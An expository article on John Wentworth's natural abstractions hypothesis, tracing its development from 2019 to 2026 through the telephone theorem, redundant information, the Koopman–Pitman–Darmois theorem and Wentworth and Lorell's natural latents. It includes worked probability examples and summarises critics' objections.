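# The natural abstractions hypothesis and natural latents

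## What the hypothesis claims and how it developed

The natural abstractions hypothesis is the conjecture that very different kinds of minds learning about the same world end up with much the same high-level concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", because the structure of the world makes those concepts far more useful than the alternatives. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), has developed the hypothesis since 2019. He is interested in it partly because an AI system that shared people's concepts would be easier to understand and instruct, since people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about the exact states of atoms.

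A rotating gear illustrates the idea. A complete description of it would list the positions and velocities of an enormous number of atoms, but nobody outside the gear has a use for that list. The next gear responds to the rotation speed, and a hand on the metal responds to the temperature. The jitter of neighbouring atoms swamps that of any single atom before it can make a predictable difference a few millimetres away. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's work, uses the gear to explain that different observers may track different properties, such as speed, mass or temperature, but all of them ignore a vast amount of information, such as the exact thermal motion of one particular atom.

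In this literature, an abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of its detail but keeps what is needed for some range of predictions. Formally, it is a function f that maps the low-level state X to a much smaller f(X). This definition is very permissive, as Wentworth noticed at the start. *What is Abstraction?* (2019) gives the example of a street map of New York, which omits potholes and power lines but can still be used to answer questions about distances and routes. Because one can always choose the questions to fit the map, any scrap of information counts as a good abstraction of something. Wentworth therefore looked for summaries that can be used to answer a large class of questions at once. For a gas near equilibrium, the temperature, volume and number of particles are enough to predict every other large-scale measurement. An abstraction of this kind is "natural", and its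 usefulness depends far more on the gas than on who is asking the questions.

A reader objected that usefulness depends on goals. If two friends want as many DNA strings as possible whose MD5 hash (the output of a standard scrambling function) is a prime number, that property is a useful concept for them. Someone replied beneath the post that this is true but doesn't matter much, because writing DNA as a string of four letters serves a very wide range of goals, while the hash serves almost none. So a natural abstraction is one that a wide variety of learners in the same world would come to use, though some learners may use unusual concepts.

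### Wentworth's three claims

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth split the hypothesis into three parts. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can contain all the information relevant far from it. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems learn and use approximately the same summaries. He regarded the first two as empirical and the third as more mathematical, because he hoped for theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, though he expected to need experiments to find out what those theorems should say.

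The argument for convergence builds on the gear example. Most of what happens in one place has no predictable effect elsewhere, so a system that makes predictions about distant things can ignore most detail. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse cannot foresee any effect on itself from the movement of each of the cat's hairs, but the cat's position and direction affect it predictably, and they would matter just as much to an animal with quite different aims. The argument depends on the premise that most cognitive systems need to predict similar things. This is easy to accept for two animals in the same field but less obvious for a system whose only contact with the world is text, and theory alone will not settle the question.

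### The breakdown of 2023

Chan and colleagues found that discussions of the hypothesis tended to conflate two claims. The convergence claim, which they call the universality hypothesis, is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis proposes a mathematical description of those abstractions as information that can be recovered from many different parts of a system. The gear's rotation speed is redundant in this sense because it can be recovered from any patch of metal large enough for the thermal jitter to average out, whereas a single atom's velocity can't be recovered from distant patches. Someone could accept that minds converge on similar abstractions and still reject redundancy as the right way to describe them.

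They divided the two claims into eight subclaims and put a background claim in front.

| Subclaim | Empirical or mathematical | Support as of March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0. The universe allows good summaries that are far smaller than the systems they describe | Empirical | Ordinary and scientific experience; some version is uncontentious |
| 1a. Most cognitive systems take their abstractions from one small pool of information | Empirical, though theorems about learning could support it | Examples and intuition; no theorem |
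| 1b. The abstractions in that pool are roughly discrete | Empirical, though theorems could support it | No theorem |
| 1c. Any general-purpose system can learn all of them | Empirical, though theorems could support it | Examples and intuition; no theorem |
| 1d. Humans and machine-learning models both use them | Empirical | Mixed results from neural networks |
| 2a. Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | Both | Partial support from proof sketches |
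| 2b. Specific formal definitions capture redundant information | Mathematical | Proof sketches; Wentworth's confidence was lower here than for most of the others |
| 2c. Most information in the universe is not redundant | Empirical | Examples; the theorems do not address it |
| 2d. Locality, noise and chaos are the reason why it is not | Empirical | Physical argument |

Discreteness (1b) matters because even a small pool of shared information could contain endless possible concepts. One system might track the gear's speed, another its temperature, and a third a weighted sum of the two, with any weights. If possible concepts formed a continuum, two minds would have little reason to settle on the same one. The subclaim is that speed and temperature stand out and the mixtures do not, apart from slight blurring at the edges. The mathematics of 2023 did not help to show this, because it identified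 all the redundant information in a system as a whole, without dividing it into separate concepts.

General learnability (1c) addresses a different worry, that an advanced AI might use natural abstractions that people happen not to have. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but picks one up after very few examples. If all general-purpose minds learn natural abstractions this easily, an AI might have concepts unfamiliar to people, but people could usually learn them, except where the AI tracks more detail than a human brain can hold. Which systems count as the relevant "cognitive systems" remains open. Wentworth's working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", meant to cover both evolved organisms and neural networks that training adjusts piece by piece.

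The table also shows that the theorems of that time established little about the world. In 2022 Wentworth wrote that abstractability was "now basically proven", subject to some loose ends. Chan and colleagues objected that the loose ends included the size of the summary, which is all the claim is about, and Wentworth agreed that he had overstated the result. They advised basing belief in most of the subclaims on examples and experiments.

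### Concepts from probability and information theory

The later mathematics relies on a few standard concepts, which one example can introduce. A drawer holds two coins that look alike. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10% of the time. Someone takes one at random and flips it twice. The two results, X1 and X2, are observables, meaning variables whose values an agent can in principle observe and predict.

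The identity of the coin is a latent variable, or latent, written Λ. A model uses it to explain the observables, but nobody observes it directly. With this latent, the model assigns probability 0.41 to two heads, 0.41 to two tails, and 0.09 to each of the mixed results. A rival model gives the same four probabilities without a hidden coin. Its first flip is fair, and its second matches the first 82% of the time. No amount of data on pairs of flips could distinguish the two models. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, connect this indeterminacy with the philosopher W. V. Quine. It is the basic obstacle to any proof of convergence, because two minds can agree on every prediction and still differ in all their internal concepts.

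Conditional independence means that the flips give no information about each other once the latent Λ, the identity of the coin, is known. Before an observer knows which coin it is, heads on the first flip raises the probability of heads on the second from 50% to 82%. Once the observer learns that the coin is A, the probability of heads on the second flip is 90% whatever the first flip showed.

Entropy measures average uncertainty in bits. For a variable with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p. A flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a flip of coin A, which is more predictable, has only 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The choice of coin, Λ, starts with an entropy of 1 bit. After one flip the observer is 90% sure which coin it is, so H(Λ|X1) is 0.47 bits. When H(Y|X) is zero, Y is a function of X.

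The mutual information of two variables is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. One flip provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about which coin it is, and the first flip provides 0.32 bits about the second. Once the coin is known, the first flip provides zero bits about the second, which is conditional independence expressed in bits. Mutual information does not measure how hard the shared information is to extract, which matters for any claim that one mind could translate another's concepts. A random string of 128 bits and a scrambled version of it share all 128 bits of information, provided the scrambling loses nothing, even if no computer could undo it in practice. Chan and colleagues pointed out that a purely information-theoretic account of abstractions does not distinguish information that is present from information that anyone can use.

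A sufficient statistic is a function of some data that keeps all the information the data contain about a chosen target. Suppose the person flips the same coin ten times and gets seven heads. This can happen in 120 different orders, and each favours coin A over coin B by odds of 6,561 to 1. The order therefore doesn't help identify the coin, and the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for which coin it is. It reduces 1,024 possible sequences to eleven counts. Wentworth's abstractions are summaries of this type, with the distant parts of the world as the target.

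The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly one distribution approximates another. If P is the true distribution and Q the approximation, it is the sum of P log₂(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it is zero only if the two agree everywhere. The order of the two distributions matters, since approximating coin A as a fair coin gives a divergence of 0.53 bits per flip, while approximating a fair coin as coin A gives 0.74.

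A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run between variables. Wentworth and Lorell read each such diagram as an equation: the joint probability of all the variables equals a product with one factor per variable, namely its probability given the variables whose arrows point to it. For the diagram with arrows from Λ to X1 and from Λ to X2, the equation is

P(Λ, X1, X2) = P(Λ) · P(X1|Λ) · P(X2|Λ).

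The probability of drawing coin A and getting two heads is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. If the equation doesn't hold, the diagram's error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the product. A diagram of the two flips with no arrows represents the equation P(X1, X2) = P(X1) · P(X2), which gives two heads a probability of 0.25, but the true probability is 0.41. The diagram's error is 0.32 bits, the mutual information of the flips.

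In their diagrams, an arrow permits a dependence without asserting one, so two unrelated coins satisfy the diagram with the arrow as well as the diagram without it. The same variable can also appear twice, as in Λ ← X1 → Λ, which means that X1 determines Λ. The error of such a diagram is the conditional entropy H(Λ|X1), which is 0.47 bits for the coins. Because every diagram has an error in bits, a theorem about exact diagrams can have a version for approximate ones. This is a considerable advantage, since hardly any everyday concept is exact.

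### From 2019 to 2026

Wentworth came to abstraction from biology and finance. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview of May 2022, he recalled that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions, but model it with systems of equations that have no visible goals or beliefs. He saw a similar puzzle in financial markets, and wanted a way to get from the low-level dynamics to the high-level description. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) argues that most puzzles about agents who are part of the world they reason about reduce to puzzles about abstraction. By December 2019 he had published *What is Abstraction?*, which already uses the phrase "natural abstractions". In early 2020, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* introduced the idea that guided the next two years, which was to keep whatever is relevant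 far away and discard the rest.

Wentworth's 2021 plan was to simulate realistic systems, compute which information matters at a distance, check whether the result matched human concepts, and then train models on the same systems to see what they learned. He hoped this would lead to what he called a thermometer for abstractions, an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment. The computations required too much computing power, and he turned to theory. The telephone theorem, a result about which information survives a long chain of intermediate steps, followed in August 2021. The summary it yields depends on what one chooses to count as "far away". *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) removed that dependence by defining abstractions through redundancy instead of distance. Chan and colleagues noted in their March 2023 review that there had still been no major experiments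 almost two years after the plan.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell then replaced these constructions with natural latents, hidden variables that satisfy two simple conditions. They presented them in *Natural Latents: The Math* at the end of 2023, mainly because the new definition could handle approximation, which the older results handled badly. Their September 2025 paper connects natural latents with translation between two agents' concepts. In August 2025 they had published a proof that if a latent satisfying a looser version of the definition exists, so does one satisfying a stricter version. That proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"), contained a fatal error. Lorell published a new proof on 11 August 2026, which the proof checker Lean has verified.

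## Information that survives over distance

Between 2021 and 2022, Wentworth proposed three mathematical definitions of a natural abstraction: the information that survives a long chain of intermediate steps, the information that survives repeated resampling of a system's parts, and the smallest latent that makes those parts independent of one another. He regarded the definitions' apparent agreement as some of his main mathematical evidence, although he had fully proved only part of it.

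### The telephone theorem

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line, and the last player usually hears something very different from the original. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) applies this picture to physics. A toaster can warm a distant thermometer only through the air in between, so the toaster's temperature is like the original message and each layer of air is like a player. Each layer depends on the toaster only through the layer before it, which makes the sequence a Markov chain, written M0 → M1 → M2 → …, where M0 is the original message.

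A layer has to include every route by which information could travel. If the first player can repeat the word a week later, that player's memory is part of every layer in between. The number of noisy steps matters more than physical distance. For example, starlight can cross many light-years almost unchanged.

Everything that Mn reveals about the original message is contained in the conditional distribution P(M0|Mn), which gives the probability of each possible original for someone who has heard Mn. This distribution is a function of Mn and a sufficient statistic for M0. According to the theorem, it settles down as n grows, so that players far along the line draw practically the same conclusions about the original. Chan and colleagues proved a formal version for chains whose variables are either discrete or have a probability density. The proof has four steps:

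1. The mutual information between M0 and Mn can never rise along the chain, because each layer has access to M0 only through the layer before.
2. It can't fall below zero either, so if it starts out finite it approaches a limit. Beyond some point, the total loss between any two layers Mn and Mm (with m further along) is therefore as small as one likes.
3. This loss equals the extra information about M0 that Mn would give to someone who already knew Mm.
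4. That extra information is the average KL divergence between P(M0|Mn) and P(M0|Mm). Since it is close to zero, the two distributions almost coincide.

Wentworth concluded that information is either almost perfectly conserved or lost over long distances. The information that survives is carried by deterministic constraints, his term for quantities that have the same value in one layer as in the next.

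Suppose that the message is one random bit, and that each player passes it on wrongly 1% of the time. After n copies the bit is right with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2. The received bit provides 0.92 bits of information about the original after one copy, 0.56 after 10 and 0.013 after 100. Someone who receives a 1 after 100 copies can be only 57% sure that the original was a 1, and this figure approaches 50%, the same as guessing, as the number of copies grows. Now suppose that the players also pass on a card, equally likely to be red or black, and never make a mistake with it. The card still provides one full bit of information about the original after any number of copies.

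Information can survive, however, without being conserved exactly at every link. Wentworth gave the example of someone who cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more pieces to match each of those, and so on. Each cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, so no string matches its predecessor exactly. But the average length of a generation changes less and less, because the errors average out over more and more strings. However many generations follow, the average estimates the original length with a standard error no larger than σ. With only one string per generation, the standard error would reach 10σ after 100 generations. In an appendix to their review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), Chan and colleagues warn that readers easily miss that information can get through even when the probability that two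 neighbouring layers agree exactly is zero at every link.

A commenter on Wentworth's post found the theorem close to a tautology. By definition, P(M0|Mn) contains everything needed to predict M0 from Mn, and the rest is just the fact that finite information cannot keep shrinking by a noticeable amount. Wentworth wanted to get from there to recognisable quantities, such as the temperature of a gas or the length of a message, but the theorem gives no general method for finding them. The commenter also pointed out that the theorem fixes the start of the chain and moves the observer away from it. People usually want the reverse, a summary of a nearby object that they can use to predict many distant ones, and the theorem does not show what that summary can safely leave out.

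### Redundancy as what survives resampling

Unlike the telephone theorem, Wentworth's 2022 definition of redundant information doesn't require a choice of layers. It starts with variables X1, …, XN, their joint distribution, and a set of actual values. At each step, one picks a variable at random and replaces its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given all the others. The redundant information is the mutual information between the original values and the values after indefinitely many steps. If the variables are human genomes, for instance, each new draw restores the stretches of DNA that everyone shares, while features unique to one person disappear.

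Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the influence of the starting values to disappear quickly, whereas Wentworth was interested in the information about those values that persists.

Let X1 be the result of a fair coin flip and X2 a written record of it. If the record is always right, the bit survives any number of draws, because each variable determines the other. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each new draw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and after 20 draws less than a thousandth of a bit remains.

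In any finite system where every combination of values is possible, the procedure eventually erases all information, so Wentworth considered systems with infinitely many variables. The result then depends on how one takes the limits in the number of variables and the number of rounds. Suppose N people measure the length of a stick, each with an error of standard deviation σ. Each round redraws the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length. After T rounds, the average measurement has drifted by about σ√(2T/N). With a million measurements and 100 rounds, the drift is about 0.014σ, and information about the original length survives. With 100 measurements and 10,000 rounds, it is about 14σ, and that information is lost. Wentworth acknowledged the problem and left it for a mathematician to settle.

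Redrawing one variable at a time also counts too much information as redundant. If a system consists of pairs of identical variables, every detail qualifies, though each appears in only two places. Redrawing several variables at once can exclude such cases, but Chan and colleagues pointed out that there was no principled way to choose how many. Each draw also relies on a probability distribution, which in practice is somebody's model of the system, and a reader worried that the resulting abstractions would therefore depend on the observer. Wentworth thought of his calculations as taking place in a "God's eye" model of the world, and expected agents inside that world to be able to measure little of use beyond its natural abstractions.

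### The smallest latent

In December 2022 Wentworth argued from how children learn words. Toddlers can recognise apples after one to three examples. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 8 million possible images. An arbitrary rule for sorting them into apples and other things would take one bit per image to specify, far more than a few examples can provide. Wentworth concluded that toddlers must already have picked out the category from general observation and only need to attach the word. A reader replied that the learner's built-in biases probably account for most of this ability. If so, the argument explains why people agree with one another, but it is weaker evidence about minds with different biases.

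A learner who has seen many trees, X1, …, XN, can use a latent variable Λ to explain what the trees have in common, provided the trees are independent once the value of Λ is known. Many latents meet this condition, including a useless one that lists every fact about every tree. Wentworth's minimal latent, Λ*, meets the condition and contains only information about the trees that every other such latent also contains. If Λ* exists, all learners who use latents that meet the condition share at least that information.

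This definition implies that the information in Λ* is redundant. With only two trees, either one can serve as a latent, because once its state is known, the other adds no information about it. Since Λ* contains only what every suitable latent contains, its information about the trees must be present in each tree. With N trees, any N − 1 of them can serve as a latent, so that information must survive the redrawing of any single tree.

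Often there is no minimal latent. For example, with two flips of the hidden coin from the drawer, neither result determines anything about the other with certainty, so no information is perfectly redundant and Λ* would have to be empty. But an empty latent doesn't make the flips independent. After ten flips, an observer would identify the wrong coin less than once in a thousand times, so the coin's identity is almost redundant, but the exact definition requires perfect redundancy. For infinite systems, Wentworth relaxed the condition so that any finite group of variables need only be nearly independent of all but finitely many others.

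He argued that the three definitions give equivalent summaries in infinite systems where each variable interacts directly with a limited number of neighbours, and he expected redundancy and minimal latents to agree even without that restriction. Chan and colleagues formalised the proof of the telephone theorem, but found only proof sketches for the connections between the definitions. One sketch is meant to show that whatever survives along a chain of layers is a function of the redundant information, because a redrawn variable belongs to at most one layer and the other layers still determine the surviving quantity. Another, the argument about trees, is meant to show that Λ* is also a function of the redundant information. Nobody had yet precisely defined the end state of the resampling, or proved that minimal latents exist in a wide range of realistic systems.

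### The hope for a simple mathematical form

A system with a small summary can still be hard to describe. Even when a gear's speed is known, the jitter of its parts still has a probability distribution over many variables. For 100 patches of metal with ten possible states each, a complete table of that distribution would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth hoped to prove that such distributions take a simple form, starting from a theorem that Koopman, Pitman and Darmois found independently in the 1930s.

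The theorem concerns independent data points that all follow the same distribution, with an unknown parameter Θ. To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution, for example, one needs only the mean and variance of the sample, however large the sample is. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem states which distributions have a sufficient statistic that stays the same size as the data grow. Under certain technical conditions, they are the exponential families, whose probabilities have the form

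P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(f(Θ) · Σ g(Xi)) · Π h(Xi).

Here g lists a few features of each data point, f(Θ) gives the weight of each feature, h is a factor that does not depend on Θ, and Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum of the features over all data points is the sufficient statistic. According to lecture notes from MIT, the features for the normal distribution are x and x², so two running totals are enough. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is not an exponential family, and it has no sufficient statistic shorter than the full list of values.

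The theorem holds only under certain technical conditions. One, given in the essay *KPD is a weak obstruction*, is that the range of possible values does not depend on Θ. For example, if numbers are drawn uniformly between zero and an unknown maximum Θ, the largest number so far is a sufficient statistic, although these distributions do not form an exponential family. The summary must also be a reasonably smooth function of the data, because one could otherwise pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.

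In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021), Wentworth dropped the requirement that the data be independent and identically distributed. His version applies when the variables, given Θ, form a Bayes net in which each interacts directly with only a few others. If a sufficient statistic of D numbers exists, nearly all the variables must follow the exponential form. When no variable has more than k others in its immediate neighbourhood (its parents, its children and its children's other parents), there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In a network wired like a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6, so a ten-number summary of a million variables would allow fewer than 360 exceptions.

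The proof uses the fact that any sufficient statistic determines the probability of each possible value of Θ, so these probabilities depend on the data only through D numbers. On a logarithmic scale, the evidence about Θ is a sum with one term per variable, and each term involves only that variable and its parents. D numbers can summarise a sum of many such terms only if nearly all the terms are weighted combinations of the same D features. Chan and colleagues formalised this proof too, apart from some regularity conditions.

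Wentworth then wanted to substitute the redundant information for Θ. This would have shown that a system's details follow an exponential family given its abstractions. Exponential families are compact to store, and *Exponential Families of Probability Measures* (2011) notes that they already describe matter in thermal equilibrium, where the features correspond to macroscopic variables. The argument required the redundant information to be low-dimensional and the variables to remain sparsely connected once that information was known. Wentworth believed he had proved the second condition, and in his 2022 plan update he was hopeful about the whole result. He later told Chan and colleagues that the proof was wrong and that he thought the whole result was 80% likely to be false. His argument that distant parts of a system are independent given the redundant information had relied on the same failed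 step, so that claim was also left without a proof.

Other work suggests that compact summaries don't always lead to the exponential form. *KPD is a weak obstruction* contains models of dependent variables that have compact summaries but follow power laws, under which extreme values are much more common. Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions*, still required a fixed number of sufficient statistics but replaced the usual likelihood function with two others that statisticians use to make estimates less sensitive to outliers. Under these functions, the distributions that meet the requirement are power-law extensions of the exponential family.

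### Low dimension, choice of variables and finite distance

None of these theorems shows that the surviving summary is small. If a computer copies a one-gigabyte file a thousand times without error, the telephone theorem applies and all 8 billion bits survive. The generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes a low-dimensional summary, so it can't be evidence that one exists. Wentworth traced his earlier overstatement on this point to intuitions from physics, where a few conserved quantities such as energy are often enough. Those intuitions had led him to treat deterministic constraints as practically implying low dimension, which he later wrote was "arguably not true in general at all". Wentworth's slides for the talk *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* present the existence of low-dimensional summaries as an empirical claim, on the grounds that people find they can divide the world into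 chunks with such summaries and that science could hardly work otherwise.

A related objection is that the definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. Chan and colleagues imagine two particles that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones, so each position gives information about the other. But physicists might equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours some divisions over others, because a creature's senses do not by default mix the states of several distant places. Erik Jenner, one of the reviewers, was not convinced, since the centre of mass of many particles is a reasonable variable that mixes distant places.

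The objection about finite distance is the most damaging, because it applies to the telephone theorem even when the summary is small and the variables are obvious. A person standing near a gear can use its rotation speed, but noise has erased all information about that speed in another galaxy, so a theory that keeps only what survives in the infinite limit would discard it. Similarly, the bit with a 1% copying error disappears in the limit, but after ten copies it still allows a correct guess 91% of the time. Chan and colleagues argued that most interesting abstractions lie at these intermediate distances, where the theorems do not establish whether there are separate levels of abstraction or a smooth transition between them.

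Wentworth described an unpublished result that covers finite systems. Suppose that 1,000 variables provide information about a target with an entropy of 10 bits, and that each step removes the variable whose removal loses the most information about the target. The losses can't total more than 10 bits, so at some step, removing any one of the remaining variables would lose at most 0.01 bits. The variables present at that point are therefore almost redundant with respect to the target. The hope was that interesting abstractions would be found at such plateaus. However, the guarantee is weak because the plateau may come only after all the information is gone.

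Wentworth agreed that a theory of abstraction has to work at finite distance, and said this had been a major focus of his for months. He had left many proofs as sketches because he expected the right formal version to involve finite approximations and did not want to perfect the wrong one. He also conceded that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. Wentworth and Lorell turned to natural latents mainly for this reason.

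## Natural latents and the guarantee of translation

Wentworth and Lorell pose the problem of abstraction using two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same world. Their models give the same probabilities for two observables, X1 and X2, but explain them with latents that may have nothing obvious in common. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latents he uses. If it is, anyone who knew the values of Bob's latents could work out the value of hers, so her concept can be translated into his terms. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice has this guarantee exactly when her latent meets two conditions, and they call such a latent a natural latent. Neither condition involves an infinite limit, and the error in each is measured in bits, so the theory applies at finite distances.

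### Rival theories with the same predictions

In 1975 Quine took an imaginary physical theory and swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout. The two versions contradict each other, because each attributes to electrons what the other attributes to molecules, but no observation could favour one over the other. Quine thought, as an ordinary person would, that they were one theory in two wordings. According to *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination* (Adeel, 2015), he held that two formulations express the same theory if they have the same observable consequences and some reinterpretation of the predicates makes one logically equivalent to the other. Alice wants a similar translation for latents.

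Quine also suspected that some rival theories differ in more than wording. A finite theory that implies an endless variety of observations must also imply additional content, which he called "stuffing", and theorists have some freedom in choosing it. He did not prove that every theory has a rival that no reinterpretation could reconcile with it. According to Adeel, he retreated from this general claim to a practical one, that scientists might never find the reinterpretation even if it existed.

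Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proved that such rivals exist for a large class of theories, those that are consistent, have axioms a computer can list, and postulate infinitely many theoretical entities, such as numbers. The construction first renames those entities and denies that the old ones exist, which only changes the wording. It then adds arithmetic about a further set of objects, and a claim, coded in that arithmetic, that the theory built so far is consistent. These changes leave every prediction the same, but by a corollary of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no reinterpretation of the original theory's terms can reproduce the enlarged theory.

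The two models of the flips from the drawer make the same predictions, but only one includes a hidden coin, so the same indeterminacy arises without any appeal to logic. Any guarantee of translation for Alice must therefore come from special properties of her latent.

### Mediators and redunds

A latent Λ is a mediator if the observables are independent of one another given its value. With two observables, the error of this condition is I(X1; X2|Λ), the number of bits one observable still provides about the other when Λ is known. Λ is a mediator to within ε if this error is at most ε. Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times, and that X1 is the first 500 rolls and X2 the last 500. The bias is an exact mediator because the two sets of rolls have nothing else in common. The bias and the rainfall in Honolulu on some future date together also form an exact mediator. Mediators can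 therefore contain any amount of irrelevant information, but they can't leave out anything the observables share.

A latent Λ′ is a redund if each observable alone determines its value, so that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. It is a redund to within ε if H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2) are both at most ε. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which one can read off any small patch. Redunds can omit any amount of information, and a constant is a redund over any observables, but they can't contain information found in only one observable.

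A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund over the same observables, exactly or approximately. For two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, the temperature is a natural latent. Each chunk contains enough particles to give a very precise estimate of the temperature on its own, which makes temperature an approximate redund. Chaotic motion destroys any other relation between the chunks' detailed states, so temperature is also an approximate mediator.

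The drawer example shows how the errors depend on the amount of data. If X1 and X2 are single flips of the same hidden coin, the coin's identity is an exact mediator, but its redundancy error is 0.47 bits, almost half of its one bit of information. If X1 and X2 are batches of ten flips each, the redundancy error falls to 0.0027 bits. The choice of observables therefore matters. Treating the 1,000 rolls of the die as 1,000 separate observables gives a poor result, because a single roll reveals little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observables into a few large ones.

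The definition also applies to a chain of steps in which one part of the state almost never changes and the rest becomes thoroughly scrambled. The conserved part is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and a much later one. In the game of telephone with a noisy bit and a perfectly copied card, the card is an exact redund between the original message and the hundredth copy. It is also a mediator to within 0.013 bits, because the hundredth copy of the bit is almost independent of the original.

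After ten copies, however, the card misses 0.56 bits that the two messages still share. Adding the original bit to the latent removes that error but creates a redundancy error of 0.44 bits. Neither choice gives a good natural latent, so the definition applies at short distances but does not always yield a clean abstraction there.

### A mediator determines every redund

The main theorem concerns two latents over the same observables. If Λ is a mediator to within ε_med, and Λ′ is a redund to within ε_red, then

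H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the exact case both errors are zero, and the redund is a function of the mediator. Wentworth and Lorell explained the idea in 2023 by picturing the mediator as a pipe between X1 and X2. Information can appear at both ends only if it went through the pipe, and the redund consists of information that appears at both ends. For two observables, the proof takes four steps:

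1. Someone who knows Λ is still uncertain about Λ′ by H(Λ′|Λ) bits. This uncertainty has two parts, the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain even with X1. In symbols, H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′; X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ, X1).
2. The part that would remain is at most H(Λ′|X1), because additional knowledge never increases average uncertainty. By redundancy it is therefore at most ε_red.
3. The part that X1 would remove is the information that X1 and Λ′ share, given Λ. X1 shares at least as much with Λ′ and X2 together as with Λ′ alone. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(Λ′; X1|Λ) ≤ I(X2; X1|Λ) + I(Λ′; X1|Λ, X2).
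4. The first term on the right is at most ε_med, by mediation. The second cannot exceed the uncertainty about Λ′ that is left for someone who knows X2, which is at most ε_red.

The total is ε_med + 2ε_red. If the redundancy errors for X1 and X2 differ, the bound is ε_med plus the two separate errors.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post from July 2024, gives an even shorter proof using diagrams. If X determines Y to within ε bits, attaching another copy of Y to X in any diagram adds at most ε to the diagram's error. The proof starts with the diagram for mediation, X1 ← Λ → X2, and attaches a copy of Λ′ to each observable. Leaving out the observables gives Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, which means that Λ determines Λ′, and the three errors add up as before.

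Neither proof restricts how the two latents depend on each other. The 2023 version, which used the looser stochastic definition of redundancy, needed an extra assumption to exclude cases where a random bit in one latent scrambles part of the other.

The theorem applies to any mediator and any redund, and several results follow when one latent is both.

**Minimality.** A natural latent is a redund, so every mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that all its information is contained in every other one. For example, two chunks of gas can affect each other only through the gas between them, so the complete microscopic history of that gas is a mediator and must determine the temperature.

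**Maximality.** A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every redund and is the largest of them. For example, one can learn from either chunk whether the gas is hotter than 50°C, and anyone who knows the temperature knows this too.

**Uniqueness.** Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they differ only in how they label their values, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the natural latents are approximate, knowing one leaves a few bits or less of uncertainty about the other, depending on the errors. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes a natural latent as a Schelling point for communication, an option people would settle on without discussing it.

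If Alice's latent is natural, and Bob's latents together form a mediator over the same observables, then Bob's latents determine hers, because natural latents are minimal. Alice needs to know nothing else about Bob. But the theorem applies to his latents taken together, so no individual variable in his model has to match her concept.

### Why the conditions are necessary

Alice can't get the same guarantee from weaker conditions. The proof uses the fact that Bob could choose X1 itself as his latent. X1 is an exact mediator, because once he knows X1, it can't give him any further information about X2. X2 is an exact mediator for the same reason. If Alice's latent is to be a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, it must be a function of X1 and also of X2, which makes it a redund by definition. Since the theorem assumes that Alice's latent is a mediator, it must be a natural latent.

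Without the assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator, a constant would satisfy the guarantee, since every latent determines a constant, but Alice would learn nothing from it. The argument also has an approximate version. If Alice wants Bob's latent to leave at most δ bits of uncertainty about hers, whatever exact mediator he uses, then hers must be a redund with error at most δ. Conversely, a redundancy error of δ guarantees at most 2δ bits of uncertainty.

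The model of the two flips without a hidden coin is a case of this, because it amounts to using X1 as the latent. A single flip leaves too much uncertainty about which coin was flipped, so Alice's concept of the coin has no good translation into that model. With batches of ten flips, Bob has enough information to identify Alice's coin almost perfectly, even if he memorises only the first batch.

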